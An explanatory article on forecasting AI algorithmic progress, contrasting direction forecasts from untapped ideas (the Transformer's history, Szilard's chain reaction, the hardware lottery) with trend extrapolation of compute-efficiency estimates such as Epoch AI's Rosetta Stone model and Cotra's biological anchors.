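# Forecasting algorithmic breakthroughs from untapped research directions and from historical trends

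## What is an algorithmic breakthrough, and what are the two ways of forecasting one?

An algorithm is a finite list of exact steps that turns an input into an output. Most problems can be solved by several algorithms, some of which need far less work than others. For example, you could find a name in an alphabetical directory of a million entries by reading from the first page, which could take up to a million checks. You could also open the directory in the middle, discard the half that cannot contain the name, and repeat, which takes about twenty checks. Algorithmic progress means finding ways for a computer to reach the same result with less computation, or to reach a result that was previously out of reach.

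For AI models the usual yardstick is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a developer spends on adjusting a model's internal numbers until it performs well. A better method lowers the training compute for a fixed level of capability, and the factor by which it does so is the compute efficiency gain. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, combines the two quantities in a simple product:

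effective compute = compute efficiency gain × training compute

*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains its best model of 2025 with 10^25 FLOP and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. From the relation between compute and performance measured in 2025, the company calculates that the old methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model. That figure is the new model's effective compute relative to 2025 methods, and it is ten times the compute used for the 2025 model. A factor of 3 comes from more computation, and the remaining factor of about 3.3 (10^26 divided by 3 × 10^25) is the efficiency gain from better methods.

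The term "algorithmic progress" is slightly imprecise, because Epoch AI counts better training data along with better algorithms, and most published estimates do not separate the two. The gain from a method can also depend on scale. In another of Davidson's invented examples, a design reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10^20 FLOP and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10^25 FLOP.

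An algorithmic breakthrough is a single new method that either makes a new kind of task possible or has a large effect compared with the usual yearly gain from algorithmic innovation, which Epoch AI puts at several-fold. Most innovations are small. Epoch AI mentions filtering training data and a newer way of encoding word order, each of which somewhat reduces the compute needed. Many such steps, together with a few larger ones, add up to the yearly gain. The boundary is a matter of degree, so people will disagree about cases near it.

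The second half of the definition is needed because a saving in computation does not describe every advance well. OpenAI's models GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. But *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports capability scores of 127 for GPT-4o and 149 for o3. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever succeeded. Pretraining loss does not depend on that stage (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*), so someone tracking only the loss would have seen almost no progress between the two models.

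### The inside view and the outside view

In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman recalls assembling a team in the 1970s to write a high-school textbook on judgment and decision making for the Israeli Ministry of Education. After about a year, the team had an outline and a couple of chapters. He asked everyone to write down privately how long a finished draft would take. The answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years.

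Kahneman then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curricula, how comparable teams had fared. Fox, embarrassed by his own answer, said that about 40 percent had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He rated this team slightly below average. His own written estimate had been as optimistic as everybody else's, because until Kahneman asked, he had not connected what he knew of other teams with the forecast for this one. The team carried on and finished eight years later, but by then the ministry had lost interest, and nobody ever used the book.

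Kahneman and his collaborator Amos Tversky called the team's first method, judging a case from its own details, the inside view. Taking the outside view means starting from a base rate, the frequency of an outcome in comparable past cases, and then adjusting for whatever is special about the current case. Kahneman writes that the close match between Fox's figures and the result was surely a fluke, and that the outside view gives a reasonable range only if the forecaster has chosen the comparison class well. The base rate here was also one man's recollection. *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes a co-written version of the story in which the chance of failure is 50 percent instead of 40 percent.

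Forecasts of algorithmic progress divide similarly into trend forecasts and direction forecasts. A trend forecast extends the measured rate of past progress without identifying the discoveries that will produce it. For example, Epoch AI projects forward the average yearly improvement in the capabilities of the best models, which is about as large as the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5, and calls the result naive. A direction forecast names open problems or unused ideas and estimates whether each will lead to progress, when, and how much. It draws on untapped directions, which are ideas that somebody has described but nobody has yet made work at full scale.

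A trend forecast mostly takes an outside view and a direction forecast mostly takes an inside view, but each can draw on both. Someone who studies a list of ideas can check how often ideas at that stage have succeeded before. Someone who extends a trend needs some knowledge of the details to judge whether past years are still a fair comparison. For example, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best capability score began growing nearly twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering) were on the rise. Extending the earlier trend would have correctly predicted further improvement, but far too little of it.

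### Four claims that a forecast can make

Forecasting a breakthrough can mean predicting at least four things: whether one will come, which one, when, and how large its effect will be. A forecaster may have good grounds for one of these predictions and none for the others. Lorica reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects that a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027. As reported, his forecast covers whether breakthroughs will come and how early, but not which ones, and it gives little indication of their size.

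It is easier to predict that some breakthrough will happen than to predict a particular one. Suppose ten untapped directions each have an independent 10 percent chance of producing a breakthrough within five years. The chance that all ten fail is 0.9^10, or about 35 percent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65 percent. A forecaster can therefore expect a breakthrough while also expecting each particular direction to fail. If the directions share an obstacle, they will tend to fail together, and 65 percent is too high. A forecast that specifies the idea, the year and the size of a breakthrough can be no more probable than its least likely part.

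### The Transformer as a forecaster could have seen it in 2016

The Transformer, the design behind most current language models, is a useful test case because many of its ingredients were public before anyone combined them. In the mid-2010s, the leading translation systems were recurrent neural networks, which process a sentence one word at a time and keep a running summary of the words so far. An encoder network compressed the source sentence into a fixed-length list of numbers, and a decoder network produced the translation from that list.

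This design had two known weaknesses. *On the Properties of Neural Machine Translation* (2014) reported that quality fell markedly as sentences grew longer, and suggested that the fixed-length list could not hold a long sentence. In the same month, *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) proposed a remedy, now known as attention. Before producing each word, the decoder gives every position in the source sentence a weight and draws mainly on those with the highest weights. This improved translation significantly. Attention did not fix the other weakness, which was that each step of a recurrent network has to wait for the previous one, leaving hardware that performs thousands of operations at once partly idle.

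KDnuggets' *Attention and Memory in Deep Learning and NLP* (2016) reported that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's research director, thought attention mechanisms were here to stay. In September 2016, Olah and Carter in effect made a direction forecast in *Attention and Augmented Recurrent Neural Networks*. They picked out four exciting directions, all of which they said relied on attention: external memory, attention to parts of the input, a variable amount of computation per step, and networks that write programs. But they presented all four as additions to recurrent networks, and they expected these "augmented" networks to matter in the coming years. They were right that attention was important, but it soon replaced the recurrent design they expected it to improve.

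Other experts favored different research directions. In July 2016, when asked about coming breakthroughs, Yann LeCun, one of the founders of deep learning, named adversarial training, in which one network generates data and a second learns to distinguish it from real data. KDnuggets' *Yann LeCun Quora Session Overview* (2016) quotes him calling it "the most interesting idea in the last 10 years in ML". Two months later, his list of areas that needed breakthroughs did include attention, alongside unsupervised learning, reasoning and episodic memory, according to O'Reilly's *Yann LeCun*.

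The best clue was a narrower result in *A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference* (Parikh, Täckström and colleagues, 2016), which presented a model for deciding whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. The model used attention to compare the words of the two sentences and, in its basic form, ignored word order. It matched or beat all earlier systems with almost ten times fewer parameters. So by mid-2016 there was evidence that one language task could be done without recurrence. It was much less clear whether translation could, because translation depends on word order.

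*Attention Is All You Need* (June 2017) introduced the Transformer, a neural network without recurrence. For each word, it computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the word's query with the keys of all the words in the sentence to get a score for each pair, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and outputs the weighted sum of the values. A signal added to each word marks its position in the sentence. During training, a layer can process all the words in a sentence at once, whereas a recurrent layer needs more successive steps as sentences get longer.

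On English-to-German translation, the smaller Transformer scored 27.3 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations, after 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP of training. The best earlier single model had scored 26.03 with about 6 times as much compute, and the best earlier combination of several models had scored 26.36 with about 23 times as much. On English-to-French, the smaller Transformer scored below every earlier system in the comparison, and only the larger version did well. Even once the results were known, the size of the gain depended on the language pair, the version of the model, and whether scores or compute were compared.

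In 2016, a well-read forecaster could reasonably have bet that something would relieve the sequential bottleneck within a few years, because several groups were working on it. It was also a reasonable guess that attention would be involved. But it was a long shot that attention would suffice alone, and convolution, a technique from image recognition, was a serious alternative. *Attention Is All You Need* itself lists three contemporary attempts to reduce sequential computation, all based on convolution.

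The timing and size of the breakthrough were even harder to forecast. Jakob Uszkoreit, who worked on both the 2016 model and the Transformer, later recalled that the team's early versions only matched the best recurrent networks. They pulled ahead after a colleague, Noam Shazeer, heard of the project by chance and rewrote the code. A forecaster reading the literature could not have foreseen that event or how widely the method would apply. The 2017 experiments covered translation and grammatical parsing, with images, audio and video left as future plans. *Transformer* (Uszkoreit, 2017), Google's announcement, described the design as particularly well suited to language understanding. Epoch AI describes later experiments in which the Transformer's advantage over recurrent networks grew with training compute, so small tests in 2016 would have understated that advantage.

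### How to score a forecast

A single probability forecast is hard to judge. If someone gives an idea a 30 percent chance and it succeeds, the forecast may still have been sensible. Many forecasts can be judged together by their calibration and their Brier score. A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as her probabilities imply, so that about 30 percent of the events to which she gives a 30 percent chance happen. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over all her forecasts, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better.

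Suppose two of ten untapped directions succeed within three years. Anna knows only that roughly one in five ideas of this kind succeeds, so she gives each a 20 percent chance. Her squared error is (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 for each success and (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 for each failure, so her average is (2 × 0.64 + 8 × 0.04) / 10 = 0.16.

Ben studies the ideas closely and gives his three favourites a 90 percent chance each and the other seven 5 percent each. One favourite succeeds, and so does one of the other seven. His average score is (0.01 + 2 × 0.81 + 0.9025 + 6 × 0.0025) / 10, or about 0.25, which is no better than answering 50 percent every time. If both successes had been among his favourites, the same probabilities would have given him about 0.08, half of Anna's score. Anna is perfectly calibrated even though she cannot tell which ideas are more likely to succeed. Ben's detailed knowledge gives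 him a better score than hers only if it helps him separate the ideas that succeed from those that fail.

Because breakthroughs are rare, a low Brier score is easy to misread. If one idea in fifty succeeds, a forecaster who gives every idea a 2 percent chance will average about 0.02 without knowing anything about the ideas. A forecaster's score is therefore more informative when compared with the score that predicting the base rate would have earned on the same questions.

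## Can a discovery be predicted before anyone has made it?

Scoring forecasts of discoveries is of little use if nobody can make such forecasts in the first place. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can, at least by rational methods, in the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*. The book attacks "historicism", his name for theories such as Marxism that claim to predict the course of history from its laws or patterns. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, sets out the argument in five steps, which run roughly as follows:

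1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences human history.
2. Nobody can predict the growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
3. So nobody can predict the course of history.
4. So there can be no theory of history comparable to theoretical physics.
5. Historicism needs such a theory, so it fails.

The argument depends on step 2. Popper defended it by saying that people cannot know today what they will first learn tomorrow. He found this convincing but admitted that it was not a logical proof, and he did not publish a formal proof until 1982. According to the preface, which naimisha_forest quotes in *Can we predict the future course of history?*, the proof shows that no predictor, human or machine, can use scientific methods to predict its own future results. Roughly speaking, the predictor would have to do the work that leads to a result before it could predict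 that result.

Alasdair MacIntyre made the argument more concrete in *After Virtue* (1981). In his example, someone in the Stone Age predicts that a person will soon invent the wheel, and a friend asks what a wheel is. To answer, the forecaster has to describe a rim, a hub and an axle, and in doing so invents the wheel himself. MacIntyre's premises are that predicting a new concept requires stating it, and that working out the concept is the discovery, so the prediction cannot come first. Ballor's *Tempering predictions of progress* quotes MacIntyre's conclusion that predicting radical conceptual innovation is "itself conceptually incoherent". He counted new concepts as one of four sources of unpredictability in human affairs, but accepted that more modest predictions were possible, as The North American Anglican's *Secular Stories Part 3* explains.

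### What the argument rules out

The argument works for the full content of a new idea. Newton could not have predicted the findings of quantum theory, because he lacked the concepts even to ask the questions. Anyone who had written down the Transformer's queries, keys and values in 2016 would have been its inventor, but would still not have known how well the design could translate between languages. In AI research, a method is often easy to describe, and the discovery is finding that it works.

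Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that step 2 is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means whatever people do not know yet, then nobody knows any of it now, but it does not follow that any such knowledge will appear, or that nobody can guess what later scientists will believe. This objection seems logically right. A better reason to expect surprises, which the article accepts, is that the past is full of them, but that is an extrapolation from history, like a trend forecast.

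The argument does not rule out several kinds of forecast. People can foresee what an invention will do without knowing how it will work. Mises Wire mentions people who predicted television at the start of the twentieth century but could not have built a set. People can forecast a rate of progress. Gordon Moore predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years, and the prediction held for decades, although he could not have listed the inventions that would make it true. People can also predict some effects of a discovery. If a new method cuts training compute tenfold, a company can work out what it could train on its existing chips without knowing how the method works.

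Finally, the argument does not apply to an idea that somebody has already described. For example, recurrent depth, in which a model runs some of its layers several times on the same token, was described years before it was used. A forecaster did not need to invent it to ask whether it would work.

Popper accepted predictions that certain developments will follow under certain conditions, but he ruled out predicting history insofar as new knowledge affects it. New knowledge can undermine even a forecast that does not mention discoveries. McDonough gives the example of Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation from population growth and finite resources but could not have known what people would later learn about producing food. Unforeseen discoveries could likewise disrupt a trend in algorithmic progress. Rescher (2012), in *The problem of future knowledge*, argues that much of future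 knowledge is inscrutable today and that a forecaster can usually become more confident only by being less specific.

### Rutherford, Szilard and the chain reaction

In September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". His doubt was reasonable given the experiments of the time, which split nuclei by firing protons at them. A successful hit could release more energy than the proton carried, but hits were so rare that the process consumed far more energy than it produced.

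Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read about the speech in *The Times*. By his own account, the dismissal annoyed him, and while out walking he thought of a way it could be wrong. James Chadwick had discovered the neutron the year before, in Rutherford's laboratory. A neutron has no electric charge, so a nucleus does not repel it. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, each split nucleus could split two more. After 80 doublings, that round alone would split 2^80 (about 10^24) nuclei, roughly the number in half a kilogram of uranium.

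Szilard had described what the element must do but did not know which element would do it. He applied for patents in 1934, and his main candidate was beryllium. Incorrect published atomic masses implied that a beryllium nucleus was heavy enough to break apart and release a neutron. He later tried indium, which also failed. One of his patent texts mentions uranium and thorium, but he put his effort elsewhere. He had nearly given up by December 1938, when Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found that neutrons break up uranium. Within a few months, Szilard and others had detected the extra neutrons, and the first reactor ran in December 1942.

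Rutherford was right about the method he knew but wrongly extended that judgment to methods nobody had thought of. Szilard was right about the function and the effect but wrong about the element. He also had no good way to predict when the discovery would happen, because it depended on an experiment that other people were doing for other reasons. People remember the story because uranium happened to have the required property. If no element had, Szilard's idea would have been just as reasonable in 1933, but few people would have heard of it. The case shows that such forecasts can succeed, but we can't tell from it how often they do.

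### How often do several people make the same discovery?

A long tradition holds that discoveries do not depend entirely on one person's chance insight. If they did, forecasting when they will come would be close to hopeless. *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) lists 148 inventions and discoveries that several people made independently at about the same time. Kelly (2010) quotes its examples of the steamboat, with five claimed inventors, and the electric railroad, with at least six. Ogburn and Thomas concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place, although nobody can know it in advance. The telephone nearly had a different official inventor, since Alexander Graham Bell reached the patent office only a few hours before Elisha Gray, according to (Roughly) Daily (2025).

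Merton (1963), a sociologist of science, noted that writers of many kinds had repeatedly pointed out such "multiples". In an earlier paper, quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, he hypothesized that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples, so it is the discoveries made only once that need a special explanation.

Lists of this kind cannot establish that, because their compilers started from successful discoveries and looked for duplicates. The lists therefore leave out discoveries made by only one person, as well as cases where the preconditions were in place and nobody made the discovery. The count also depends on how broadly the compiler describes an invention, since five people can each invent a steamboat with a different design. Clancy makes the first of these points in *How common is independent discovery?* and then looks for studies that cover a whole field.

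The rates in those studies are low. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2 percent said someone had already beaten them to the result of their current project. Clancy assumes that respondents were halfway through on average, and puts the risk of being beaten at about 2.5 percent per project. In structural biology, where a central database records nearly every solved protein, 2.9 percent of proteins involved independent discovery. The number of formal disputes over who invented first suggests a rate of about 0.02 percent for US patents.

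Clancy uses these figures to estimate how long an idea might go unpublished if its discoverer dropped it. If the chance that someone else publishes it is 2 to 3 percent a year, the chance that nobody does so within 20 years is 54 to 67 percent (0.97^20 to 0.98^20). This assumes that the yearly chance is constant, which it may not be, so the estimate could be too high or too low. But periods when researchers were isolated from each other also suggest that rediscovery can take a long time. After the Cold War, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis took a problem that had stumped him for 20 years to a Soviet colleague, and learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems.

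More people pursue ideas that look important in advance. The most popular group of related proteins in the structural biology data attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. If the yearly chance of discovery is 10 percent, the chance that an idea goes undiscovered for twenty years falls to 0.9^20, or about 12 percent. Clancy concludes that the fragile discoveries are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards. Louis Pasteur, for example, accidentally gave chickens a weakened strain of cholera and later found that they resisted a dose strong enough to kill an ordinary chicken.

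The number of groups working on a problem predicts a discovery better than the availability of its ingredients does. The ingredients of the maser, the forerunner of the laser, were available for decades before Charles Townes combined them, according to a history quoted by (Roughly) Daily. By contrast, several groups were already working on the bottleneck that the Transformer removed.

### Why would a promising idea stay unused?

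MacIntyre's argument doesn't apply to a direction forecast, but there is a selection problem. If an idea is promising and well known, somebody should have made it work by now. That nobody has is evidence against the idea, and how strong that evidence is depends on why nobody has succeeded.

One possibility is that people tried the idea and it failed. Suppose a forecaster gives an idea a 50 percent chance of being workable, and thinks that a serious attempt at a workable idea succeeds 60 percent of the time. After three independent failures, the chance that it is workable is (0.5 × 0.4³) / (0.5 × 0.4³ + 0.5), or about 6 percent. But if the attempts were so small that even a workable idea would have succeeded only 5 percent of the time, three failures lower the chance only from 50 to 46 percent. The forecaster needs to know how good the attempts were, which is often hard to learn because many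 researchers do not publish their failures.

An idea may also need more computation, or a different kind of machine. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) argues that ideas often win because they suit the available hardware and software, regardless of whether they are better than the alternatives. Its main example is deep neural networks. By 1989 researchers had most of the necessary algorithms, including backpropagation, which calculates how to adjust a network's internal numbers to reduce its errors. The approach still took about three decades to become widely accepted.

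Hooker attributes much of the delay to ordinary processors (CPUs), which handle long, varied sequences of instructions well but are poorly suited to the large matrix multiplications in neural networks. Graphics processors (GPUs), developed for games and film, perform many simple operations at once. Researchers began using them to train neural networks in the 2000s. In 2012 Google used 16,000 CPU cores for a system that learned to classify cats. A year later, another team solved the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

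A forecaster could have predicted part of this. Essays from the early 1980s already argued that neural networks would need massive parallelism, which supports the kind of conditional forecast Popper allowed, that neural networks will improve if cheap parallel hardware arrives. The date was much harder to predict, because the hardware came from another industry. The delay was even longer for Charles Babbage's analytical engine, a programmable computer that he designed in 1837. He struggled to make parts precise enough, and suitable electronics appeared only around the Second World War. By then, no continuous line of work connected his designs to modern computing, and others had to rediscover his main concepts.

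Hooker compares breakthroughs to the happy families in *Anna Karenina*, which need many things to go right at once. If an idea needs five independent conditions, each with an 80 percent chance of being met, the chance that all five are met is 0.8^5, or about 33 percent. A forecaster who examines only the algorithm will tend to be too optimistic.

"It needs better hardware" can also be an excuse for a bad idea. Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different machines. Capsule networks, an alternative design for image recognition, ran reasonably well on CPUs but very poorly on GPUs and other specialised chips, so their failure to spread is weak evidence against the design itself. The excuse is more credible if the idea's proponents can say how much computation it needs and when that much will be affordable. An idea that needs a new chip will probably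 be delayed longer than one that runs on existing chips, since Hooker estimates that a new generation costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years to develop. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the possibility that hardware built for Transformers is now holding back text diffusion, a different way of generating text.

Fashion is another explanation, though it is hard to separate from tools. From the 1960s to the mid-1980s, most AI researchers favored symbolic methods, which represent knowledge as explicit facts and rules. Hooker points out that the field's main programming languages, LISP and Prolog, suited logic but were awkward for neural networks. An idea that is unfashionable for such reasons is more promising than one its supporters abandoned after careful tests.

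Some ideas look unused only because the people using them don't disclose them. Szilard assigned his chain-reaction patent to the British Admiralty in 1936 to keep it secret, so someone surveying the public literature a year later would not have found it. A company with a working method also has an incentive to keep it secret. A forecaster who relies on publications may therefore predict a future date for a breakthrough that has already happened.

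It is also possible that hardly anyone has looked. The low rates of independent discovery that Clancy reports make this plausible for obscure ideas, so long neglect is only weak evidence that such an idea doesn't work. Twenty years without success is much stronger evidence against an idea if many capable groups have pursued it with adequate machines. If a workable idea had a 10 percent chance of success each year, it would have only about a 12 percent chance of going twenty years without success.

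## How is algorithmic progress forecast from its historical trend?

A trend forecast extends a measured rate of past progress into the future, so it doesn't require judging why an idea is still unused. It does require some reason to expect the rate to continue. For AI, researchers usually give the rate as a yearly gain in compute efficiency. At 3× a year, a result that takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP today would take 3 × 10^24 FLOP a year from now and 10^24 FLOP in two years.

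### Two ways to measure the rate

The simpler way is to choose a level of capability, find the least training compute anyone had needed to reach it by each date, and fit a line through the points. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI did this for image recognition in 2020, using the accuracy of AlexNet, the neural network that won the field's main contest in 2012. By 2019, the best methods reached that accuracy with 44 times less compute. The compute required had therefore halved every 16 months, or fallen by a factor of about 1.7 a year.

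Anson Ho, who surveyed the published estimates for Epoch AI, calls this the "lines on a graph" approach. It assumes little about how compute and capability are related. But few models land near any given capability level, and companies often keep their training compute secret, so a trend line may be fitted to only a handful of points. Ho gives the extreme example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after the rival model Grok 4, performed about as well, and used about a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold reduction every month would compound to a reduction of 5^12, or about 240 million times, over a year. That figure is implausible, but smaller errors caused by release timing are harder to spot.

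The alternative is to fit an equation relating capability, compute and time to all the models at once. This uses more data, but if the equation is wrong, the estimated rate may be wrong too. Ho and colleagues took this approach in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), which covered only pretraining. They estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, meaning it fell roughly 3× a year. Their original 95 percent confidence interval was 5 to 14 months, or 1.8× to 5.3× a year. With updated data, the interval widened to 1.5× to 64× a year.

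Their equation treated every company's methods as equally good at any given date, which is clearly false. Parker Whitfill, who has also estimated the rate, argued that this could make the result far too high or too low, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower than estimated. In his survey, Ho calls Whitfill's argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own paper.

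### The Rosetta Stone model

Measuring a long trend requires a measure of capability that stays useful for years, and most benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) do not. Early models score close to zero, and a year or two later the best models get nearly everything right. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by combining 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single scale. Their equation is:

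score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

Here C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent.

For example, on a benchmark with a difficulty of 2.09 and a slope of 2, GPT-4.5, which has an estimated capability of 2.09, would score 50 percent. GPT-5, at 2.65, would score σ(1.12), or about 75 percent, and GPT-4o, at 1.77, would score σ(−0.64), or about 35 percent. The fitting procedure finds the capabilities and difficulties that best reproduce the actual scores. It can therefore compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as results from other models link their benchmarks.

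A second equation relates capability to training compute, F_m:

C_m = k × log F_m + b

The parameter k measures how much capability rises with more compute, and b, which earlier denoted a benchmark, now measures the quality of the model's algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for the same capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb / k).

Ho and colleagues estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models in a family share a training recipe. k averaged 0.168, which means that ten times as much compute adds about 0.39 units of capability. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The yearly efficiency gain is therefore exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6×.

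The result is very sensitive to k because k is in the denominator of an exponent. LLaMA 2, with a k of 0.20, gives 4× a year, while LLaMA 3.1, with a k of 0.12, gives 20×. Across the three families, the estimates range from 1×, meaning no progress, to 50×, including statistical error. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to leave it out. They also had too little data to check whether the gain is the same at every scale, as the equation assumes.

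The capability scale also allows a forecast that requires no compute data. The best models gained 0.55 units a year, with a 95 percent interval of 0.45 to 0.67. By the estimate above, better methods would have added about 0.3 units a year even with no extra compute. The remaining 0.25 corresponds to training compute growing four- to fivefold a year. Extending this trend to October 2028 adds about 1.65 units. Ho and colleagues use a rough relation between the scale and the length of tasks that models can complete to forecast that models will by then complete tasks that take a person 17 weeks, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. This forecast would be too high if growth in compute slowed, even if algorithmic progress continued at the same rate.

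### How far apart are the estimates?

Some estimates are much higher than 6×. In 2025 Aaron Scher measured what he called "catch-up" progress, or how fast the compute needed for a capability falls once some model has reached it. He fitted trend lines at many capability levels and estimated 16× to 60× a year. Critics thought this was too high because later models are more likely to have been tuned to the benchmarks and to have had reasoning training, and because test questions have had more time to leak into training data. At one capability level, Scher's trend line implied 30,000× a year, which Ho treats as an obvious outlier.

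Such figures can also be too high because developers often train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, and estimates usually count only the small model's compute. The reduction in compute then looks like algorithmic progress, although someone had to train the larger model first. This matters more for forecasting when a new capability will arrive than for forecasting when a competitor could copy an existing model.

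The table compares the main estimates. It includes one by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), who used a statistical model.

| Estimate | Method | Gain per year | Stated range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown (2020) | Line through image-recognition results | 1.7× | – |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Statistical model of language-model pretraining | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) | Statistical model, mostly pretraining | 3× | 2× to 40× |
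| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Rosetta Stone model, mostly pretraining | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| Scher (2025) | Lines at many capability levels | 16× (median) | 2× to 200× around his overall guess of 20× |
| Ho's survey for Epoch AI | Judgment, including later stages of training | 10× | 2× to 50× |

Together, the error bars in Ho's survey run from about 1.1× to 300× a year. He still thinks the true rate is probably several-fold, because different methods all allow for rates that high. He also compares individual models. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but did far better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, which suggests a rate of 2× to 5× a year. His best guess is 10×, with an 80 percent chance that the true rate is between 2× and 50×, though he says this guess might change from day to day.

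This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the studies use overlapping sets of public models and share the same gaps. The gaps are largest for post-training, the stages that follow pretraining, because developers publish too little about the compute these stages use to establish a reliable trend.

Experiments avoid some of these problems because the experimenter knows how much compute each model used. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models with the published recipes and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, newer data gave a 12.0× gain and newer model designs gave a 3.7× gain. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44× over six years, or only 1.9× a year. Another set of experiments, which Ho discusses, implies 2.23× a year at 10^23 FLOP, although its largest run used only about 10^18 FLOP.

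The controlled experiments give a lower rate than most observational studies. That rate may be too low for leading companies, since the experiments test small models and leave out post-training. Patel and Han also leave out any method that a company kept secret. But the observational figures could be too high for the reasons already given. A forecaster who used 10× a year without considering the experiments would probably be overconfident.

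The disagreement matters because the yearly factor compounds, so a forecast that progress will continue at the historical rate can imply very different gains. Over three years, efficiency would rise 27× at 3× a year and 1,000× at 10×. The ends of Ho's 80 percent range, 2× and 50× a year, give 8× and 125,000×. A thousandfold gain would take about ten years at 2× a year, a little over six at 3×, three at 10×, and less than two at 50×.

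### The biological anchors forecast

A well-known forecast shows the effect of assuming too low a rate of algorithmic progress. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, wrote a report on when AI might transform the world. She estimated how much training compute this would need by comparison with biological quantities, or "anchors", such as the computation a human brain performs over a lifetime. She then projected when a developer could afford that much compute, given trends in hardware prices, spending and algorithms, and arrived at a median date of around 2050.

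She had few studies of algorithmic progress to use, and the most relevant was Hernandez and Brown's. She assumed slower progress than they had measured, with compute requirements halving every two to three years, an efficiency gain of roughly 1.3× a year. One of her reasons was that researchers make faster progress on things they can easily measure, such as accuracy on a standard image test, than on the capabilities that matter for transforming the world.

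This adjustment was sensible but went in the wrong direction, since later estimates for language models were mostly 3× a year or more. Over the six years from 2020 to 2026, Cotra's rate cuts the compute needed by a factor of about 5, while 3× a year cuts it by a factor of 729. According to Ho's survey, the writer Scott Alexander argued that underestimating algorithmic progress may have made her median more than a decade too late. Cotra has since moved her forecast earlier, probably to sometime in the 2030s.

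She would have done better by using Hernandez and Brown's rate unchanged, so the case doesn't show that extrapolation is useless. But even their rate of 1.7× a year gives only about 24× over six years. The larger problem was that image recognition from 2012 to 2019 was a poor guide to language models in the 2020s. Kahneman's warning about choosing a comparison class also applies to choosing a trend.

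### Has the trend held?

Ho and colleagues tested their method by extending the capability trend as if it were September 2024. The projection slightly underestimated the capabilities reached over the following year. They chose the least favorable date they could, just before reasoning models appeared, and all the models that set new records after it were reasoning models.

The error would have grown with time. Ho and colleagues also fitted a trend whose slope could change once. In the best fit, the slope increased by a factor of 1.95 in April 2024, from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. A forecast that extended the old slope for two years past that point would have been about 0.67 units too low, more than the entire increase from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5.

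The acceleration may not have been real. In simulated data with no change of pace, the method still detected an acceleration 38 percent of the time on average, and the 1.95× result fell just short of the 2× threshold that Ho and colleagues had set. However, the length of tasks that models can complete also began to grow faster in the same year. Epoch AI estimates that this growth accelerated by 40 percent, starting in October 2024.

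Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports no acceleration on another index, based on WeirdML V2, a coding benchmark that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. One explanation is that developers had not trained their models for such conditions. If so, the 2024 acceleration was real but uneven, and forecasters should check which capabilities a trend covers.

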